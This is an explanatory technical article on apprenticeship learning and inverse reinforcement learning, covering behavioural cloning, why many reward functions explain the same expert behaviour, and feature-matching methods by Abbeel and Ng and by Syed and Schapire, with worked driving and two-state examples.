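# Why apprenticeship learning restricts the reward function: hand-engineered features, Gaussian processes and deep reward models compared

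## What apprenticeship learning is and why it needs a reward function

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The computer first looks for a reward function that makes sense of the expert's choices. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. The computer then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Engineers have used this approach to fly remote-controlled helicopters through aerobatics and to predict the routes of taxi drivers (Arora and Doshi, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a Google Maps project. Its model of travellers' route preferences has 360 million parameters and draws on 110 million trips.

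Many reward functions explain the same driving equally well, so behaviour alone never determines which one produced it. Every method therefore has to limit the reward functions it considers, or penalise some more than others. That choice affects how much data the method needs and what it does in situations the expert never met.

### Driving as a decision problem

Most work on apprenticeship learning describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. One example is the simulated motorway in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), where a car travels on a three-lane road at a fixed 25 metres a second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic.

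A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as which lane the car is in and where the other cars are. An *action* is a choice open to the driver. The simulated car has five actions: it can steer into any of the three lanes or drive beside the road on either side, which is sometimes the only way round slower traffic. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so with γ = 0.99, a collision ten seconds away would count 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, as much as one now.

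A *policy* π is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives a probability for each action. Its *value* is the discounted reward it collects on average,

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E averages over starting states, the policy's own randomness and the behaviour of the traffic. An *optimal policy* has the highest value that any policy can reach. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out the standard way to find one: in each state, pick the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of whatever state comes next, assuming optimal choices from then on. When the transition probabilities are unknown, reinforcement learning approximates the same answer by trial and error.

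All of this requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. Driving well means trading off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, the number of lane changes and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they did not believe they could confidently specify such a function, even though they could both drive.

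Hand-written reward functions tend to leave things out. Arora and Doshi consider a car merging onto a motorway, with a reward of +1 when an action near the junction brings its speed closer to that of the nearest car and −1 when it does the opposite. This reward covers speed matching but doesn't penalise the car for cutting in just ahead of the vehicle behind. Gammelli and colleagues add that optimisation can exploit such gaps in ways the designer never wanted.

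### Copying the expert's actions

A driver who cannot write down a reward function can still drive while a computer records the states and the actions taken in them. These recorded sequences are called *demonstrations*. Each of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations lasted two minutes, or 1,200 samples. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that reproduce the expert's behaviour directly and methods that look for the objective behind it.

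Researchers call direct copying *behavioural cloning*. It fits a policy to match the expert's action in as many recorded states as possible, much as one would train a program to label photographs. The idea dates back to at least the late 1980s, when ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to turn 30-by-32 images into driving actions.

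The weakness appears once the policy drives by itself, because its training covers only the states that the expert visited. A small error moves the car somewhere the expert never was, where the policy has no examples to follow and its next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case: a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For a two-minute drive at ten steps per second (T = 1,200) and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the bound allows 144 mistakes, compared with the 0.12 expected if errors did not compound.

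Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and retrains on everything collected so far. Where an expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, this makes the error grow with T instead of T². However, the expert must remain available during training.

How badly errors compound depends on the problem. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with a logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it assigns a lower probability to the expert's action. They show that the length of the task then need not matter, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range and the policy class is not too complex.

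For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the expert and the copy are both smooth and deterministic. This can happen even in a system that damps out disturbances on its own. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can cloning from sufficiently varied demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in execution, and recommends testing policies on the full task.

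### Inferring a reward and planning with it

The other route is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then computes a policy that earns high reward. Abbeel and Ng argue that reinforcement learning already treats the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain why it should transfer. If the car starts to respond differently to the steering, say on a wet road, the transition probabilities have changed and a copied policy may be useless. The preference for not hitting other cars still holds, so a planner can use it to work out new actions.

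Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, go further and claim that compounding error is not an issue for IRL, because a learned cost (a reward with its sign reversed) ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting one decision at a time. That seems too strong without qualification, because the exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers IRL when the learner has no further contact with the environment. Their proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions.

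So the protection seems to come from the second step. The learner plans with a model of the road, or practises on it, and encounters the states that its own mistakes lead to. It can then find a way back from the left lane even if no demonstration includes that manoeuvre. But this only works if the learned reward function assigns sensible rewards to states that the expert never visited. The demonstrations contain no direct evidence about those states, so their rewards have to come from assumptions about what reward functions look like.

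Apprenticeship learning builds such an assumption into its goal. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) uses a definition in which the designer assumes that the unknown true reward function belongs to a set called the *reward class*. The learner seeks a policy that does at least as well as the expert on every function in that class. Such a policy also does at least as well as the expert on the true function, so the learner doesn't need to identify which function that is.

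### Occupancy measures

To compare a learner with an expert on many reward functions at once, it helps to separate what a policy does from what that is worth. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π does the first job. For each state s and action a,

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …],

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t under that policy. It counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The formula for value adds up reward step by step. Grouping the same terms by state and action instead gives

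V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a),

with the sum running over all state-action pairs.

Suppose γ = 0.99, so that the occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and a driver's total occupancy is 60 in the middle lane, 30 in the right and 10 in the left. If the reward is 1 in the right lane, 0.5 in the middle and 0 in the left, the driver's value is (1 × 30) + (0.5 × 60) + (0 × 10) = 60. A different reward function would change the weights in that sum but not the occupancies.

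The gap in value between expert and learner is therefore the sum of (ρ_expert − ρ_learner) × R. This gap is zero for every reward function when the two occupancy measures are identical. If they differ anywhere, some reward function gives the two policies different values, but the learner is penalized for the difference only if the class of allowed reward functions contains such a function.

### A class can be too small or too large

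Abbeel and Ng described their motorway to the learner with 15 numbers, or *features*. Five gave the car's position across the road, and ten gave the distance to the nearest car in its lane. If a designer had kept only the first five, every reward function in the class would depend on road position alone. A learner that spent the right share of its time in each lane would then earn as much reward as the expert under every one of those functions, even if it hit other cars. This problem is called *underfitting*. Ho and Ermon point out that when no reward function in the class captures what the expert was doing, the method will not recover an expert-like policy.

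If the class contains every possible reward function, a learner can do at least as well as the expert on all of them only by matching the expert's occupancy measure everywhere. If it takes some action in some state less often than the expert, it earns less under the function that gives a reward of 1 for that state-action pair and 0 for all others. Both occupancy measures have the same total, so if the learner's is never lower than the expert's, the two must be equal.

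With unlimited demonstrations, this method would imitate the expert perfectly, but with only two minutes of driving it goes badly wrong. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in the sample, so their estimated occupancy is exactly zero and the learner must never visit them. If a gap of three car lengths in the left lane happened not to occur in the demonstrations, the learner must avoid it. This is *overfitting*, which means the method treats accidents of the sample as part of the task.

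A designer can also keep a large class and add a *regulariser*, which penalises some reward functions more than others. Among functions that explain the demonstrations about equally well, the method then picks the one with the lowest penalty. A strict limit on the class is the extreme case, with a penalty of zero for members and infinity for everything else. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit. Each reward function is a weighted sum of given features, and the vector of weights may not exceed a fixed length. The cap matters because doubling every reward doubles the gap between two policies without changing which is better.

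Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft penalties are generally better than hard limits, and illustrates this with polynomials. A 15th-order polynomial can fit complicated data that a quadratic cannot, but it also fits the noise when there are only a handful of points. Wilson's alternative keeps all 15 powers and penalises the higher ones more, for instance by adding Σ λʲwⱼ² to the error, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and λ is greater than 1. On three toy regression problems, this version did as well as or better than the other two at every amount of data. People usually justify a hard limit on the grounds that a smaller set of candidates takes less data to narrow down, but the penalised polynomial gets much of that benefit without ruling out any candidates.

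It is unclear how far this lesson applies to rewards. Someone fitting a curve sees noisy values of the function itself, and enough of them will outweigh a mild preference for some functions over others. In apprenticeship learning, only the expert's actions are observed, and Rawat and Rust explain that many reward functions remain possible even when the expert's policy is fully known. The restriction or penalty can therefore still affect which reward function is chosen, however much data is collected.

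Three families of methods differ mainly in how they restrict the reward function. The oldest writes the reward as a weighted sum of features that an engineer chose in advance, so the algorithm learns only the weights. Gaussian process methods put a probability distribution over reward functions and assume that similar states tend to earn similar rewards. Deep methods use a neural network to compute the reward, in principle from raw inputs such as camera images, and add penalties to constrain the network.

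For all of these methods, the designer must decide how small the class of possible reward functions should be. Two minutes of demonstrated driving may be enough to fit a reward function with fifteen weights, provided the designer included the relevant features, such as the distance to the next car. A neural network with millions of weights relies less on the designer choosing the right features in advance, but countless settings of those weights will fit the same two minutes of driving.

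## 2000: many rewards explain the same behaviour, including zero

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) was the first paper to set out inverse reinforcement learning formally. It starts with the easiest version of the problem, in which the learner knows how the environment works and what the expert would do in every state. Even then, many reward functions make the expert's policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy* and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

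### Which rewards make the expert optimal

Consider a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward depends only on the state, and the learner doesn't know R(A) or R(B). The expert switches when in A and stays when in B.

In both states, the expert picks the action that leads to B. Starting in B, the expert collects R(B) at every step, which is worth R(B)/(1 − 0.9) = 10R(B). Starting in A, the expert collects R(A) once and then moves to B, which is worth R(A) + 0.9 × 10R(B) = R(A) + 9R(B). Choosing B is optimal if B is worth at least as much as A, that is, if 10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A).

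Ng and Russell's condition does the same job for any finite number of states. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities when the expert's action is taken, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the same table for another action a. The values of the states under the expert's policy are (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

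(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every row. Each row compares the average value of the next state after the expert's action with its average value after a. In the two-state world, both rows reduce to R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because both sides of every comparison are zero. Any other constant reward c passes too, because every state is then worth 10c and it makes no difference where an action leads. Every policy, including the expert's, is optimal under such a reward.

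### Choosing a reward by margin and size

Ng and Russell choose, from the rewards that pass the test, the one that best separates the expert's choices from the alternatives. They maximise the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all states. They cap the size of each reward so that scaling can't inflate the sum. They also subtract λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values (the *L1 norm*), which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. The problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

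With a cap of 1, the programme for the two-state world maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

Raising R(B) from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the objective and subtracts a penalty of λ, as does lowering R(A) from 0 to −1. If λ is below 2, the solution is therefore R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gain and both rewards are zero, the degenerate solution that the method was meant to avoid.

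Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker derive a formula for this threshold that works for any number of states in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025). They suggest searching for a λ just below the threshold to get the simplest nonzero reward. In larger worlds the change is usually less abrupt. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes how the reward becomes simpler as λ rises, with fewer states having any reward.

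Nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that A is unpleasant, even though the programme assigns it −1. An expert who received 0 in A and 1 in B would behave the same way, as would one who received 5 and 6. The particular numbers come from the objective and the cap. Ng and Russell described their criteria as heuristics, which seems right.

The heuristics can still work well. Zhu and colleagues tried them on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions and a 10 per cent chance of a random move at each step. They gave the algorithm the optimal policy for all 256 squares. The learned reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means two rewards are proportional and a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy for the learned reward matched the expert's in 94 per cent of squares. The constraints make the expert's action one of the best in every square, so the other 6 per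 cent are presumably ties. The test used only one map and a perfect expert.

Recordings of real behaviour are often less consistent. Zhu and colleagues warn that an expert who pursues several goals in turn may take conflicting actions in the same state, which makes the programme likely to return a zero reward. In their example, a snake on a 48-by-48 grid chases a reward that reappears at a random square each time the snake reaches it. They split the recording wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece, but in their test they supplied the split points themselves.

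### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. *Potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, changes the reward without changing which policies are best. It assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′.

The additions cancel over time. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second, once discounted, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, and that depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 in the two-state world gives the following rewards:

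| State and action | True reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | 0 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 |
| B, switch | 1 | −9 |

The true reward is for being in B. The shaped reward is for moving into B, with an equal penalty for leaving. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order, even though they seem to reflect different motives.

Any further ambiguity depends on how the expert is modelled. An expert who always takes the best action reveals which action that is, but not how much better it is than the others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes all the rewards that fit such an expert. One can choose any value for each state, set the reward for the best action to produce that value, and give the other actions any rewards that make their values lower. *Identifiability in Inverse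 Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which the reward is positive for whatever the expert does and zero for everything else.

An expert who sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, because the frequencies show how close the alternatives are. In the *maximum-entropy model*, more rewarding behaviour is exponentially more likely. Cao and colleagues prove that if the expert follows this model, then for any choice of state values v(s), exactly one reward function fits:

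R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where α sets how random the expert is and E averages over the next state.

The result is plausible because a policy contains fewer independent numbers than the reward function. With n states and k actions, the learner must find nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the two-state world, the learner must find four rewards from two independent probabilities.

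Economists reached this result earlier. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) credits it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people make choices over time. Kang also shows that the economists' standard model and the maximum-entropy model predict the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate find that if the expert follows the maximum-entropy model and the environment stays the same, every reward that fits the expert's behaviour ranks the policies in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. They consider it unrealistic to assume that people follow this model.

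### When the environment changes

Suppose the switch in A starts to jam and works only one time in ten, while the switch in B still works. Under the true reward, a planner in B should stay there, but one that uses the shaped rewards in the table will leave. It loses 9 by going to A, but then collects 9 every time it presses the switch, even when nothing happens. It spends about ten steps in A for every one in B.

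The demonstrations couldn't rule this out because the switch never failed in them. A reward of 9 for *arriving* in B, with nothing for a failed press, would have fitted them equally well and would still work with the jammed switch. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general when a reward may depend on the next state. If the transition probabilities change, even in one state, some of the rewards that fitted the old behaviour have different optimal policies in the new environment. On their 0-to-1 scale of disagreement, rewards that fit the same behaviour can be 1 apart after the change.

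They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the basic ambiguity result to continuous states and actions. It finds that the reward can vary by potential shaping and on any events with zero probability under the expert's policy. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee of transfer, but they don't show that a typical learned reward will transfer badly.

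Observing an expert with a different discount factor can show which reward is the true one. Let α = 1 in the two-state world. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert chooses the action leading to B 71 per cent of the time under both rewards in the table. With a discount factor of 0.5, an expert would choose it 62 per cent of the time under the true reward and 99 per cent under the shaped one, a difference large enough to detect from a modest number of observations.

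Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the policies of two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, or face different transition probabilities, determine that reward up to an added constant if the two settings differ enough. A condition on a set of linear equations defines how much difference is enough. If the settings barely meet this condition, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

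Rawat and Rust report that a learned reward will transfer if the transition matrices of several environments are linearly independent, even though the demonstrations don't fully determine that reward.

The expert's environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a pair of small environments in which every reward that fits the optimal demonstrations in the first also fits those in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. A reward learned only in the second may therefore fail in the first. For a driving system, recordings from several kinds of road could be more useful than many more hours on one motorway.

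### Trivial, ambiguous and memorised rewards

A learned reward can fit the demonstrations and still be of little use, for at least three different reasons.

The reward may be *trivial*, which Skalse and Abate define as giving every policy the same value. Zero is the obvious case, but there are others. Applying the potentials above to a reward of zero gives 9 for moving from A to B, −1 for staying in B, −10 for leaving B and 0 for staying in A. These numbers seem to distinguish B from A, but every policy that starts in A collects exactly 0 in total.

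Trivial rewards were still a problem in 2026. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that a constant reward satisfies all their constraints. They rule it out by choosing the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor, which is similar to Ng and Russell's margin.

An *ambiguous* reward separates good policies from bad ones, but other rewards explain the demonstrations equally well and would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Both columns of the table are examples. More recordings from the same environment can't settle which reward is right, so we need a rule for choosing one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, argue that this choice needs an explicit criterion and propose the centroid, roughly the middle of the set of candidate rewards. *Statistical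 analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead defines a least-squares reward as its target. Such rules make the answer reproducible, but they don't provide evidence about what the expert wanted.

The third possibility is a reward that only encodes the sample. Setting every v(s) to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula leaves R(s, a) = α log π(a | s), so the reward for an action depends only on how often the expert takes it in that state. They point out that the usual maximum-entropy fitting formula is equivalent to this choice, which in effect assumes that the expert cares only about immediate reward.

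Even with unlimited data, that reward is one of many that explain the expert, and with only a few recordings it also overfits. Suppose the recordings show the expert from the earlier example, who stays in B 71 per cent of the time, in B only five times. There is an 18 per cent chance that all five actions are "stay". The estimated probability of switching is then zero, so its logarithm, the learned reward for switching, is minus infinity, although the expert switches 29 per cent of the time. More demonstrations fix the overfitting, and results from 2020 onwards estimate how many a given reward class needs.

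Extra data helps less when the demonstrators share a weakness. Kim and colleagues warn that maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give high rewards to frequent actions even when those actions are poor. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall barely changed for a maximum-entropy method, from 0.564 to 0.550, but fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for their own method, which keeps only the rewards compatible with all the demonstrators.

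In a second test, a small language model learned a reward from five demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The maximum-entropy reward scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one only 32 per cent of the time, worse than the 50 per cent that a constant reward would achieve. Kim and colleagues' method reached 70 per cent. But it needs an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, which they acknowledge may not be available.

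### How a restriction can pick the wrong reward

A smaller reward class can, in theory, remove the ambiguity. Economists often do this with an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they treat as known. Kang shows that the expert's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine every other reward if the anchor's reward is zero. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, because the model already specified the cost of a new one.

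In the two-state world, the natural anchor is "stay". Setting its reward to zero in both states gives the unique answer in the right-hand column of the table, which is wrong if the expert really gets 1 for each step spent in B. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair for predicting behaviour in the original environment, but the jammed switch example shows that setting the anchor's reward to zero can greatly affect predictions in a new one.

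Another option is to let the reward depend only on the state, a restriction that neural-network methods adopted from 2017. In the two-state world, this gives the true reward in the table, up to a constant. But suppose the expert is a courier who earns 9 on arriving in B and pays 9 to leave. The state-only reward is then wrong, although it fits the courier's behaviour perfectly. Each class of rewards gives a single answer, but we can't tell from the demonstrations which class to use.

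The state-only restriction doesn't always remove the ambiguity either. Every move a knight makes on a chessboard changes the colour of its square. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 10 on every black one doesn't change which moves are best, because the 9 added on a white square cancels the discounted 10 subtracted on the next square (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). Cao and colleagues give a condition that excludes such cases. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one move. When each move has only one possible outcome, a maximum-entropy expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. The knight's board fails this condition because the squares a knight can reach in one move from any given square are all the same colour, so no chain connects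 a white square to a black one.

The restriction can also cause underfitting. An expert in the two-state world who finds switching tiring might stay in whichever state they start in. If the reward depends only on the state, staying in A requires R(A) ≥ R(B) and staying in B requires R(B) ≥ R(A). Only constant rewards satisfy both conditions, and with any positive λ, Ng and Russell's programme returns a reward of zero in both states.

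Cao and colleagues give a test that would detect this mistake for a maximum-entropy expert. A state-only reward exists only if a set of equations has a solution, and there are usually far more equations than unknowns. In the two-state world, the odds of switching in A must be one divided by the odds of switching in B. Someone who rarely switches from either state fails the test, so the designer would know to allow rewards for actions as well. The courier passes it, even though the courier's reward comes entirely from moving.

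## 2004 to 2010: rewards as weighted sums of hand-chosen features

Ng and Russell's first linear programme has a separate unknown reward for every state. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, that makes 16,384 unknowns. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng reduced the problem to a much shorter list of numbers by assuming that the reward has the form

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each φᵢ is a feature that an engineer has chosen in advance and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. Only the k weights are unknown. Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

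### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Because the weights are the same at every step, they can move outside the sum that defines a policy's value:

V(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the policy's *feature expectations*. The driver in the earlier example had a total occupancy of 60 in the middle lane, 30 in the right and 10 in the left. If the features are the three lanes, that driver's feature expectations are (60, 30, 10). They leave out everything else in the occupancy measure, such as where the other cars were.

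A learner with feature expectations of (58, 31, 11) falls 2 short of the expert in the middle lane and is over by 1 in each of the others. Because the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the worst reward for this learner puts a weight of 1 on the middle lane and 0 on the rest, which leaves it 2 below the expert. Abbeel and Ng's proof limits the gap using the straight-line distance between the learner's and expert's feature expectations, √(2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.4, which is slightly looser. If that distance is at most ε, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's for every reward in the class, including the true one. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without learning the expert's true reward.

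### The max-margin loop

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing weights and planning with them:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

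Step 2 is the same calculation as fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the expert is one group and the learner's policies are the other.

In a simple example, a car can reach any of three lanes immediately. The first policy stays in the left lane, which gives it (0, 0, 100) against the expert's (60, 30, 10). The weights that give the expert the largest advantage over this policy are (0.53, 0.27, −0.80), with a margin of 112. The best policy for those weights stays in the middle lane, which gives it (100, 0, 0). The weights that best separate the expert from both policies are (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41), with a margin of 37, and the best policy for those stays in the right lane. No weights now give the expert a higher reward than all three policies, so the margin is zero and the loop stops.

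The learner then picks one of its policies at random at the start of each drive, choosing the middle lane with probability 0.6, the right with 0.3 and the left with 0.1. Its feature expectations equal the expert's, so its value also equals the expert's under every reward in the class. But this learner never changes lane during a drive, while the expert may have done so constantly. The last weights in the loop also penalise the middle lane, where the expert spent most of the time, so they describe the expert's preferences poorly even though they were useful for finding a missing policy.

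A designer who doesn't want a random mixture can inspect the policies and choose one. Abbeel and Ng show that inspecting k + 1 of them is enough, however many the loop produced.

### How many demonstrations are enough

In practice, the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng bound the error in each average with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean. They then add up the chances of a large error over all k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls short of the expert's by no more than ε if

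m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With γ = 0.9, no policy can have a value above 10, so ε = 1 allows a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum. For δ = 0.05 and 15 features, the formula gives 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,000 demonstrations. For 64 features it gives about 100,000.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so it gives the same number of demonstrations for fifteen features whether the simulator distinguishes a thousand traffic patterns or a billion. An engineer could remove the restriction by giving every state its own feature, but on the 128-by-128 grid the formula would then give about 44 million demonstrations.

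### A grid and a motorway

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far less data than this. They divided the 128-by-128 grid into 64 square blocks and used one feature per block, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its attempts failed and moved it in a random direction.

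Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three simpler ones. The first copied the expert's action in each square the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule of action for each block. Across 20 grids, apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. The block rules never reached it, because one rule per block is too crude to describe the expert's policy, although 64 numbers are enough to describe the reward. This is good evidence for learning rewards instead of actions, but the test favours their method because they built the true reward from the same blocks.

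A learner that knew in advance which blocks had rewards, about six on average, needed even fewer demonstrations. The formula also gives a lower number when there are fewer features, but its figure for six features, about 6,600, is much too high. This is expected because the guarantee has to hold for every environment and every reward in the class.

On the simulated motorway, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from polite to deliberately hitting other cars. Using the 15 features described earlier, Abbeel and Ng ran the loop for 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. These are some of the results for the polite style, in which the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left:

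| | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's feature expectation | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 |
| Learner's feature expectation | 0.0001 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 |
| Weight | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |

The learner's driving was close to the expert's, and the weights mostly made sense. But the weights for the left and middle lanes differed little, even though the driver meant to prefer the middle. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned reward for a collision was slightly positive. Nobody had specified a true reward for any of the styles, so Abbeel and Ng could compare behaviour but could not measure how much value the learner lost.

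### When the true reward lies outside the class

The guarantee assumes that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward. Abbeel and Ng state that if the best weighted sum is wrong by at most e in any state, the extra loss is at most proportional to e. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, bound the extra loss by 2e/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because an error of e at every step can change the values of the expert's and the learner's policies by up to e/(1 − γ) each.

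Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, which is fair if the features are slightly wrong everywhere. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the extra loss is at most 1. But if a feature is missing, the guarantee can become useless. Suppose the true reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and no feature registers collisions. Even if the class allows a constant reward of −0.5, that is wrong by 0.5 in every state, and the formula's bound on the extra loss is 10, which is the whole difference between never colliding and colliding at every step.

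The demonstrations don't show how large e is, because the loop stops once the learner matches the features it was given. The guarantee also covers only the environment where the expert drove, and it measures success against the expert, who may not be very good.

### Weights that cannot be negative

Matching feature expectations copies the expert's mistakes too. In 2007, Syed and Schapire removed this drawback by also asking the engineer whether each feature is good or bad. They defined every feature so that more of it is better, and required the weights to be non-negative and add up to one.

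"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a policy to maximize its lead over the expert, and the other picks the reward weights to minimize that lead. If the weights were fixed first, the policy player could reply with an optimal policy, which is at least as good as the expert. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the policy player can guarantee the same result when choosing first, provided it can mix policies. A single mixture of policies therefore does at least as well as the expert under all allowed weights.

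The learner may do better than the expert. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the worst case for the learner puts all the weight on the feature where its lead over the expert is smallest. So if the learner beats the expert on every feature, it has a higher value whatever the true weights are.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it plans for the current weights, then reduces the weights of features on which the learner is doing well, so the next plan concentrates on those where the learner lags. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's method.

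Syed and Schapire tested their method and Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed, ignored collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior too, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

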